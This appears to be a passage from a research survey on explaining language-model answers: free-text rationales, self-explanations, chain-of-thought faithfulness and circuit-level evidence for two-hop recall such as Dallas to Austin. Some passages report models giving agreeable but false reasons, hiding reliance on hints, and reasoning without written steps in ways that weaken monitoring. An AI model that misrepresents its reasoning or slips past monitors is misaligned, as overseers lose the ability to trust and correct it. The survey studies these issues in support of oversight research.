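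Giving each answer a single label is misleading when the answer depends on both the prompt and the model's memory. Suppose the prompt also includes the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas". A model could combine that fact with one it recalls, that Dallas is in Texas. If a detector labeled the answer "context" because "Austin" appears in the prompt, the label would hide that the model had to supply the relation between Dallas and Texas from memory.

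A detector could in principle label each step separately, but an investigator would first have to know the steps, and none of the methods described here finds them. Copying memory heads comes closest, since it transferred a specific detail about a person, but Kahardipraja and colleagues chose the person and the detail in advance.

The kind of relation can also affect how well source detection works. In Brink and colleagues' test with false statements, the probe's macro-F1 was 0.76 to 0.84 for geographical relations but 0.37 to 0.63 for relations about companies and their products, which were almost absent from its training data. A probe for the source may therefore need training examples of the relevant relation, even though its output doesn't identify that relation. Identifying the relation requires a probe trained to recognise it or an intervention on the stored fact.

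## Written explanations by people and by models

When an answer depends on an unstated fact, a person explaining the answer will usually state that fact. This is a free-text explanation, written in the explainer's own words. An extractive explanation is a selection of words from the input. Token attribution produces extractive explanations, since its scores can be used to select the top few words.

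*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) discusses an example from CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions with explanations by crowdworkers. The question is what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the right answer is "full of air".

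A person could usefully highlight "not", "basketball" and "hole" in the question. The crowdworker instead wrote, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." The question doesn't state this rule, which applies equally to tyres and balloons. The highlighted words help only a reader who already knows it.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) argues that extractive explanations necessarily fall short on questions like this. Another question in the dataset is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", and the crowdworker's explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Highlighting "hamburger" and "friends" leaves out the link between the meal and the good time.

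### How much an explanation adds

Written explanations often fail to supply the missing fact. Sun and colleagues compared CoS-E with ECQA, a later and more careful set of explanations for the same questions. They showed people both explanations for 120 questions and asked whether each gave additional background knowledge. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations did, compared with 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations.

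One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 explanations in a portion of CoS-E, and 88% contained no background knowledge. The entire explanation for a question about why someone would like a large house was "This word is most relevant". The basketball explanation was one of only 59 that added knowledge without giving away the answer.

An explanation that gives away the answer is easy to mistake for one that explains it. When people saw an ECQA explanation without its question, they still picked the right option 78% of the time. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that only restated the question and answer as a statement. They then asked people whether they would give the dummy or the crowdworker's explanation to someone who lacked the background knowledge. For ECQA, people chose the crowdworker's explanation in 73% of cases and the dummy in 9%. For CoS-E, they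 rejected both in 92% of cases.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turned the dummy explanation into a baseline for an automatic measure. REV estimates how much an explanation adds to a sentence that only restates the question and answer:

$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the explanation and $b$ is the restatement. The evaluators $g$ and $g'$ are language models that Chen and colleagues trained to predict the answer, one from $r$ and $b$ together and the other from $b$ alone. For the running example, $b$ would be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" and $r$ might be "Dallas is in Texas". If adding $r$ raised the probability of "Austin" from 0.40 to 0.88 (invented numbers), REV would be $\log(0.88/0.40)$, or 0.79. An explanation that only repeats $b$ should score about zero, and one that points to a different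 answer, below zero.

Crowdworkers' explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA and 0.24 on CoS-E, which fits the human study. They averaged only 0.08 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where many explanations just fill in a template such as "A implies B". REV and human judges ranked four sources of explanations in the same order on 230 ECQA questions. Two older measures, which check only whether an explanation helps a model predict the answer, gave high scores even to the empty restatements.

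REV doesn't check facts, and it can give a high score to a good argument for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues applied it to step-by-step reasoning by two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their reasoning had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99.

Both studies show what people need from an explanation, which for common-sense questions is often a fact that the question leaves out, but neither shows what a model used. REV depends only on the text and the two evaluators, so it would give "Dallas is in Texas" the same score whether a two-step model, a direct model or a person had written it.

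### Tests of whether explanation and answer belong together

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5, a small language model from Google with 220 million parameters, to produce an answer and an explanation together. Such a model might learn the two tasks separately, so that its explanations have no connection with how it chooses its answers. The researchers ran two tests for signs of a connection.

The *robustness equivalence* test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the same processing produces both the answer and the explanation, both should fail at about the same noise level. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured an explanation's quality by how much it improved another model's accuracy on the question.

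On the first version of CoS-E, the model's answers and explanations did not degrade much until the variance of the noise reached 15. Accuracy dropped most between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and gave a sensible reason. At 20 it produced no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

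*Feature-importance agreement* tests whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words.

1. Use gradients to score every input token twice, once for its effect on the answer and once for its effect on the explanation.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that matter most for the answer, and retrain the model on the masked text.
3. Check whether the explanations get worse than they do after masking random tokens.
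4. Repeat the test in the other direction, masking the tokens that matter most for the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

The model passed both tests on all three datasets, in both directions. But Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as a necessary sanity check, not as proof of faithfulness.

The direct model from the theory can output the fact that Dallas is in Texas but doesn't use it to answer. It could still pass both tests, because adding noise to "Dallas" or masking it would damage both its answer and its explanation.

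In a different design, called a pipeline, one model reads the question and writes an explanation, and a second model answers from the explanation and the options without seeing the question. This forces the answer to depend on the explanation, but it lowers accuracy. The second model got 84.8% of the CoS-E questions right with crowdworkers' explanations, but only 53.5% with the first model's. Even good explanations weren't always enough without the question, because people tend to leave out what the question already makes clear. On a later version of CoS-E, accuracy with crowdworkers' explanations rose from 68.6% to 80.8% when the second model could also see the question.

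The pipeline wouldn't remove the need for background knowledge in the Dallas example either. If the first model wrote only "Dallas is in Texas", the second would still have to supply the capital of Texas from its weights.

### Asking a model to explain itself

A current model that has answered "Austin" will readily explain that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This explanation states the relation, which no score for a prompt word can do. The explanation is correct about geography, but the direct model could write the same sentence, so it does not show how the model reached its answer.

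*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives several reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own answer. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, and models may give agreeable but false reasons.

Self-explanations can also be extractive. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate how important each word in a movie review was to its verdict on the review. In removal tests, these ratings did about as well as leave-one-out and LIME, but often differed from them on which words mattered. Quite different explanations of the same verdict can evidently do about equally well on such tests.

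Researchers can test a model's free-text explanations by inserting a possible influence into the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets the standard that an explanation should mention the insertion if, and only if, it changed the decision. Models often fall well short of this standard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The test suits hints because an experimenter can add or remove them, but changing the prompt does not remove a fact from the model's weights.

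The best recent case for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. In their experiment, a model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

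$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if the explanation raised the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as medical diagnoses and income. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also scored higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This suggests that self-explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

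Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models into making the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

These results are encouraging for decisions based on stated features, such as a patient's age or chest pain, but they don't extend easily to unstated relations. Mayne and colleagues kept the questions in each pair similar so that predictions wouldn't depend on the model's knowledge of the world. They give an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the same model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill,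 an observer has to know what information the model has about dollar bills.

The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin" suggests a method for answering a similar question about Houston, but an observer predicting the model's answer has to guess whether the model has also learned where Houston is. A wrong prediction could come from an unfaithful explanation or from a wrong guess about what the model has learned.

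### Writing the relation before the answer

A model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought. If it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before "Austin", then "Texas" is a token that can receive a score. This improves on scoring the prompt alone, because the written sentence can be a cause of the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for a faithful account: causal relevance (the written steps matter to the computation), causal dependence (the conclusion depends on them), completeness (they include every critical cause) and soundness. A sentence about Texas may be correct and still meet none of these conditions.

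Two simple tests would ideally distinguish three ways in which a model might treat the sentence.

| Test | Model needs the sentence | Model reads it but could do without it | Model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer at once | No reliable answer | Austin | Austin |
| Change "Texas" to "Kansas" in the sentence | Topeka | Topeka | Austin |

The first test shows whether the model can answer without writing an explanation, and the second shows whether it uses the explanation it wrote. If an attribution method replaces "Texas" with other states, the word could get a high score in both of the first two columns, even though the model in the second column did not need to write it. Treating that score as a measure of how little the prompt mattered would repeat the self-attribution fallacy.

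Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran a stricter version of the second test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. They filled prompts with invented facts about made-up names, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The questions required two to six steps, and the model had to write each intermediate name before answering.

For each step, the researchers altered one fact in the prompt so that the step led to a different name. They recorded the model's internal activations where it wrote that name and copied them into the same step of the original run, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the step carried information to the answer, the answer should change to the one the altered fact implied.

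In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, this happened for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when the copied activations went to a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 54.8% overall, and it fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones. These figures cover only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format.

The usual test, editing the written name itself, changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. The gap was largest on two-step questions, at about 20 percentage points. Text editing may therefore make written reasoning look more faithful than it is, especially on easy questions.

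The 76.9% result is encouraging for written reasoning, but the experiment favoured it by ruling out background knowledge. The Dallas question is much easier to answer from memory. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model that has already learned the answer may write out the steps anyway. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning, where the model settles on its answer before it starts writing the reasoning.

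Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, tested questions that do depend on background knowledge. In one, the model must name the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse. The bridge entity is Justin Bieber, and the answer is Pattie Mallette. For three models with eight or nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2), they compared the bridge entity the model named in its reasoning with the one a probe could read from its activations.

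In 32% of Llama's cases, 43% of Qwen's and 54% of Gemma's, the reasoning named a bridge entity that the probe did not detect. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reached their answers by a shortcut. In 17.5% of Llama's cases, the probe found the correct bridge entity but the reasoning didn't name it.

The shortcut explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. A model that writes "Justin Bieber" must have produced the name somehow, so the probe's failure shows only that the name wasn't readable at the positions it checked. The models also answered just 20% to 33% of these questions correctly, so many of the mismatches must come from failed attempts. (Direct tests of an internal bridge come under "Evidence from inside the model".)

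Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their reasoning match the probe. With the best method, agreement rose from between 0.45 and 0.51 to between 0.59 and 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were smaller, at 0.08 to 0.11, when measured with a second internal tool that they had not used in training. The training mostly changed what the models reported, not how they worked. For instance, after one form of training, Qwen stopped claiming an undetected bridge in about 21% of cases. Such training could make written explanations more honest, but only to the extent that the probe is right.

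Even when writing helps a model, the words may not matter. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses the term "scaffolding" for reasoning that greatly improves accuracy even though its specific steps are interchangeable. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which leading models did arithmetic with filler text that consisted of the numbers from 1 to 100. Many of the models became more accurate, although the filler contained no working. GPT-5.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 98.5% to 100%.

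Newer models can also do more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

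One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model with GPT-6 Astra's ability has little need to write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers "Austin".

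## Evidence from inside the model

When a model answers "Austin" without writing any reasoning, its internal computation is the only record of how it reached that answer. Researchers with access to the model's weights can search that computation for signs of Texas and change it to see whether the answer changes. Such experiments could distinguish a model that first identifies Texas from one that goes directly to Austin, even if both gave the same answer to every prompt.

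### How a model recalls a fact

A transformer processes a prompt in layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, which at first represents little more than the token itself and later takes in information from the rest of the prompt. Two kinds of component update the list. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each token's list separately. Every component adds its result to the existing list, so the final list for a token is a sum:

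$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} \Delta_{\text{head}} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting representation, and each $\Delta$ is what one component adds to it. The model predicts the next word from the final representation of the prompt's last token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, helped to establish the standard account of how these components recall a fact. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it has three steps:

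1. Information about France builds up at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle and later layers. For "Los Angeles", this would be "Angeles".
2. Attention heads move information about the relation, "capital of", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads retrieve the object, "Paris", from the output of MLPs at earlier positions and add it to the last token's list.

On this account, by the time the model retrieves "Paris", the position of "France" holds both the word and facts the model has looked up about the country. A token score for "France" therefore can't separate the word's contribution from that of the facts.

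Later research has revised the third step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that recall depends on several mechanisms whose contributions add up, and not on a single lookup. Suppose, in an invented example, that only three words compete to come next, and that the subject and the relation each add 2 points to every word that fits them:

| Next word | Points from "France" | Points from "capital" | Total |
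|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| euro | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| London | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The model turns points into probabilities by taking the exponential of each total and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. "Paris" gets a probability of 0.79 with both sets of points, 0.47 with either set alone and 0.33 with neither. The interaction between the two words is therefore 0.79 − 0.47 − 0.47 + 0.33, or 0.18, even though no component in the example combines them. An interaction between "Dallas" and "capital" is likewise weak evidence that the model joins two facts in an intermediate step.

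Models also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early-layer MLPs play a key role in recalling facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models concentrate factual associations more in attention. A method limited to MLPs could therefore work well on a GPT-type model but miss much of the recall in a Qwen-type model.

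### Reading a relation with a probe

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether a probe can identify the relation a model is using just before the model outputs the object. They studied three Llama models and one Qwen model, each with one to eight billion parameters.

The sentences came from the validation set of FewRel, a dataset of sentences labelled by relation. The set has 700 examples of each of 16 relations. One sentence describes a woman as the wife of one person and the mother of another, with blanks in place of their names. The model had to write out the full sentence with the blanks filled in. The probe used the model's activations from right before the second name, Tiger Shroff, to classify his relation to the first person, Jackie Shroff. The correct label was "child".

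The probe's inputs were the contributions of individual attention heads. The contribution of head $h$ at position $t$ is a sum over the earlier tokens $j$:

$$\Delta_h(t) = \sum_j W_h\,\bigl(a_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)\bigr)$$

Here $a_h(t,j)$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, $V_h(j)$ is the information the head takes from that token, and $W_h$ converts this information into the form the head adds to the running sum.

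In the first test, the probe was given five examples of each of five relations and then classified new sentences. Guessing would score 20%.

| What the probe could read | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's contribution separately | 90–91% |
| The full state after attention | 75–87% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token only | About 65% |

Much of the signal about the relation evidently comes from tokens other than the subject, which fits the standard account. However, separate head contributions need enough training examples. With one per relation instead of five, they gave 38% to 43%, while the full attention state gave 59% to 66%.

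A harder test used all 16 relations, and macro-F1 fell to between 67% and 72%. Results varied widely between relations, as these figures for Llama 3.1 8B show. The last column gives the number of different objects each relation has in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Relation | F1 | Possible objects |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99% | 88 |
| Original language of a film or TV show | 90% | 783 |
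| Located in or next to a body of water | 79% | 23,979 |
| Mother | 47% | 371,609 |
| Part of | 40% | 576,931 |

Probes did better on relations with few possible objects and worse when the same two entities tend to have several relations at once, as a mother and child do in Wikidata. Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may represent these relations in overlapping ways, but their evidence is correlational and can't establish the cause. None of the 16 relations links a city to its state or a state to its capital.

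They also traced each of the probe's decisions back to heads and tokens. The probe scores each relation by multiplying its inputs $x_m$ by weights and adding up the results. Let $\Delta W_m$ be the weight for the chosen relation minus an average of the weights for the other relations, in which close rivals count for more. **HeadScore** adds up $\Delta W_m x_m$ over all the inputs from one head. Since every input is itself a sum over tokens, **TokenScore** can do the same for a single token $j$:

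$$\text{TokenScore}(j) = \sum_m \Delta W_m\,\bigl[\Delta_{h_m}(t,j)\bigr]_{d_m}$$

The bracketed term is the part of input $m$ that came from token $j$. Here, $h_m$ is the head and $d_m$ is the position in that head's list of numbers. In a sentence that the probe correctly classified as "crosses", the phrase "crosses the river" and the word "Bridge" scored highly.

A high score for "Bridge" might mean the probe had merely learned which words go with which relation. Popovič and Färber found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between TokenScores and how typical each word was of the predicted relation. Between 5% and 8% of the probe's errors clearly fitted a pattern of relying on typical words.

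TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's answer, as Popovič and Färber stress. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it gives the name of a relation, but the probe has to choose that name from a list the researchers supplied, even if no relation on the list applies. The sentences also express their relations in words, such as "mother of", so the probe may be detecting what the model has read in the prompt rather than what it knows from training.

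### From Dallas to Austin

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. A direct model that has also learned where Dallas is might represent Texas every time it reads "Dallas", and a probe would find Texas even though the answer doesn't depend on it. The memory-or-context probes trained on AttriWiki have the same limitation. To find out whether the model uses Texas, an investigator has to change the model's representation of the state while leaving the prompt alone.

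The first obstacle is finding that representation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and there may be no "Texas neuron" to change. Lindsey and colleagues addressed this with an attribution graph, which maps how internal features influence one another and the output on one prompt. They built the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps.

1. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a single recognisable idea.
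2. They ran the prompt and added error terms to make up the difference between the substitute and the original. They copied the original model's attention patterns without trying to explain them.
3. They calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and removed those with little effect.
4. They labelled the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, then grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

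In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" group and the capital-promoting group then activate a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

Because the graph describes a model with substitute parts, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original. They tested it by changing groups of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

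| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The capital-promoting group weakens, but "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress the capital-promoting group | The model no longer names a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaced the model's "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is direct evidence that the representation of Texas influences the answer. Token scores can't provide this evidence, because they only score the words of the prompt, which were the same before and after the swap.

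The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies on each route. Lindsey and colleagues set the suppressed features to a negative multiple of their usual values, a stronger change than switching them off. A change this strong could override a shortcut that the model usually relies on heavily. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention than others, especially when the replacement was not an American state. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore resembles a mixture of the two-step and direct models, in unknown proportions.

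### Bridge entities on a larger scale

One successful example might be due to a lucky choice of prompt. Testing more is difficult mainly because labelling and grouping the features can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write a short description of each feature in Gemma-2-2B, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words it promotes, and then to sort the descriptions into groups. Each graph in the capitals test cost about five cents.

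The method found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 capital questions. Patel and colleagues checked the graphs for the other three by hand and found suitable features that the method had failed to group in two of them, but none in the third.

GPT-5 mini's input included the question and Gemma's three most likely answers, so the group name "Texas" could have come from its background knowledge of geography. Patel and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing it to base group names only on the feature descriptions. Their interventions are a better safeguard, because setting the bridge group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling its activity raised it, even on questions Gemma had initially answered incorrectly.

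Patel and colleagues knew which state or country to look for in each question. To see whether the method could also find something unexpected, they ran it on 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. Another model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top ten and judged two worth reporting. One passage describes a highway that leaves a city and "begins to follow the North". Gemma's next word was "Fork", and several groups of features concerned rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. Gemma went on to name a river, the North Fork of the Flathead.

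This may be the closest any of these studies comes to finding unstated background knowledge that nobody had specified in advance. The yield was low, though. Patel and colleagues also did not report an intervention on the river features, so it is uncertain whether "Fork" depended on them.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same route without a trained set of features, by grouping neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to the same prompt words and push towards the same answers. On the Dallas prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that promotes the names of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

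These results fit a two-step route, but "Austin" remained the most likely answer when the "Dallas Texas" group was switched off. The group may leave out some of the neurons that represent Texas, or the model may have another way to reach the answer. Since the group responds to both the city and the state, switching it off also can't separate the effect of the bridge entity, Texas, from that of the subject, Dallas.

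### Swapping one state for another

Weakening "Austin" is a less demanding test than replacing it with a specific different answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the more demanding test on all 50 US states, again with Gemma-2-2B. They grouped features by where they peaked across four or five related prompts. A feature that peaked on "Texas" in every prompt was classed as representing Texas, and one that peaked on whatever word came just before "Austin" was classed as helping to produce "Austin".

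They then swapped states in 2,450 combinations, suppressing the features for the original state and amplifying those for the target state. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation included the first part of the target capital's name.

The swaps succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer, and 4.2% for the most influential features in the graph. The labels therefore capture something about the features beyond their influence.

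The 72.8% figure is generous, because it counts the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, and Birardi and Paulo tried other strengths when the first one failed. At the default strength, success depended heavily on which features they changed:

| Features swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State | 24.1% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |
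| State and capital | 43.6% |

The 24.1% success rate for swapping only the state features is the most relevant to the bridge entity, because swapping the capital features can promote the new answer directly, without the model working it out from the state. This rate is much lower than the headline figure, but far above the 0.2% of pairs on which random features succeeded at the default strength.

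In one failed swap, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, and the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas that isn't the capital. The swap seems to have activated the right state without getting the model to apply the right relation. On other subjects, success rates were 77.8% for the writers of books with a named character, 41.7% for the founders of companies that make a named product and 18.9% for the first names of painters.

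For the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with a published set that people had labelled by hand. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, their groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-labelled groups for 38. Shuffling the hand-made labels reduced the latter number to zero.

In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, though they almost never produced the intended new one. Disrupting a model's computation almost anywhere can make it less likely to answer "Austin", so suppression alone is weak evidence that a feature represents Texas. Patel and colleagues' finding that amplification makes correct answers more likely is stronger evidence, because random damage would rarely do that.

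### The relation between the entities

These experiments all identify Texas but not the relation that links it to Dallas. In an attribution graph, the relation appears only as an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" with a number for its strength. The number doesn't distinguish "is located in" from "is a well-known city in" or from a loose association between two names that often occur together. Readers supply the label from their own knowledge of geography, as they do for the interaction between "Dallas" and "capital".

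Automated methods have made little progress on explaining relations. Patel and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to break up any group whose name described a relation or a verb of containment, because such groups usually reflect grammar. This makes the graphs easier to read, but it may also remove evidence about "located in". Birardi and Paulo have a category for relationship features, which are active across a whole phrase instead of peaking on one word. Their method names each of these features after the word that activates it most, such as "containing". The swaps tested cities, states and capitals, so they don't show what relationship features do.

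Arithmetic is a useful check because an earlier study found that a model adds numbers using one pathway for exact digits and another for rough size. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic process. Most names referred to digits in the question or to numbers in general. The groups still scored well on automated tests of how easily a language model could match them to their descriptions, so a graph can evidently have clear labels but leave out the process that connects them.

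An intervention on the relation itself would keep Dallas fixed and change "located in" to another relation, for example by making the model retrieve a state that borders the one containing Dallas. Popovič and Färber cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues that separated relation information from subject information at the last token and moved it between prompts, which suggests that such a test is feasible. The test would have to show that the model used the transferred relation to find the bridge entity, which the swaps of Texas for another state don't show.

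### Gaps in the graphs

Attribution graphs leave out a large part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does. The error terms in a graph measure how much the substitute components miss, but nobody can interpret them.

Birardi and Paulo measured the gap for the Dallas prompt in Gemma. Their eight groups contained 458 features, and 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer ran entirely through them. For the smaller hand-labelled set, the figure was 30%. The remaining influence could include shortcuts, further traces of Texas or something nobody has thought of.

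Both studies also took attention patterns as given when they built their graphs. This is a serious omission for factual recall, because attention heads carry the relation to the last token and retrieve the object. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt without explaining why a head attended to "Dallas". Birardi and Paulo let attention respond freely during their swaps, which makes a success more convincing. They think this mismatch between the swaps and the graphs may account for some of the failures.

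Some interventions are less independent of the graph than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues held part of the network at fixed values while they changed features, so some of the effects in the earlier layers were bound to agree with the graph. For this reason, they regard changes in the final answer as the most important evidence. By that standard, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas" when they suppressed "Dallas".

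Whether a graph shows a bridge entity can also depend on the components used to build it. Patel and colleagues repeated their analysis with Gemma's raw neurons in place of trained features. GPT-5 mini could place only 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the features. For a question about Burlington, only the features included a group for Vermont. The absence of a bridge entity from one graph is therefore poor evidence that the model skipped that step.

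Most of the evidence comes from small models and simple facts, although Arora and colleagues also tried their method on the larger Qwen3 32B. A question about a state capital has one bridge entity with a familiar name, which makes it easy to find and swap. For an everyday rule such as "heat melts ice", it is not obvious which feature to replace or what answer should result.

### More than one circuit

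A circuit is a part of the network that can account for a particular behaviour. Even a complete and accurate circuit might not be the only one for that behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) tested this on a simple task with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After text such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word.

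They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. Both circuits got every example right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they had only 96 in common. As a share of all the connections in either circuit, the overlap was

$$\frac{96}{2{,}351} = 4.1\%$$

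The pattern held for other tasks, including grammar and code documentation, where pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the task with names, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

They explain this by pointing out that a model's final state is a sum of many contributions. The number of possible subsets grows very fast with the number of contributions. Thirty contributions already have more than a billion subsets, so some quite different subsets are bound to add up to nearly the same total. If "Mary" scores comfortably above the alternatives, small differences between the totals don't change the answer.

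Chen and colleagues conclude that several circuits support the task at the same time during normal operation. The evidence for this is less clear than the evidence that several circuits can do the task in isolation. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, or other parts of the network interfere when the first circuit is missing. Either way, the second circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the intact model relies on it.

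They identified three connections that could do the task alone with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. An investigator who tested the connections one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when a prompt mentions Dallas twice. Any intervention that switches something off can mislead in this way. If a model still answers "Austin" after an investigator switches off "Texas", it may normally use Texas but have another route to the answer.

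Chen and colleagues did not test factual recall in their main experiments, so the number of separate circuits that can get from Dallas to Austin is unknown. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku already contains two routes, and another method might find different ones. The state swaps are less vulnerable to this problem. If replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", then the model's representation of the state affects the answer, whatever other components are involved. The swap doesn't show that the route through Texas is the only one, or that the model would fail without it.

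## Explanations that use outside facts and training documents

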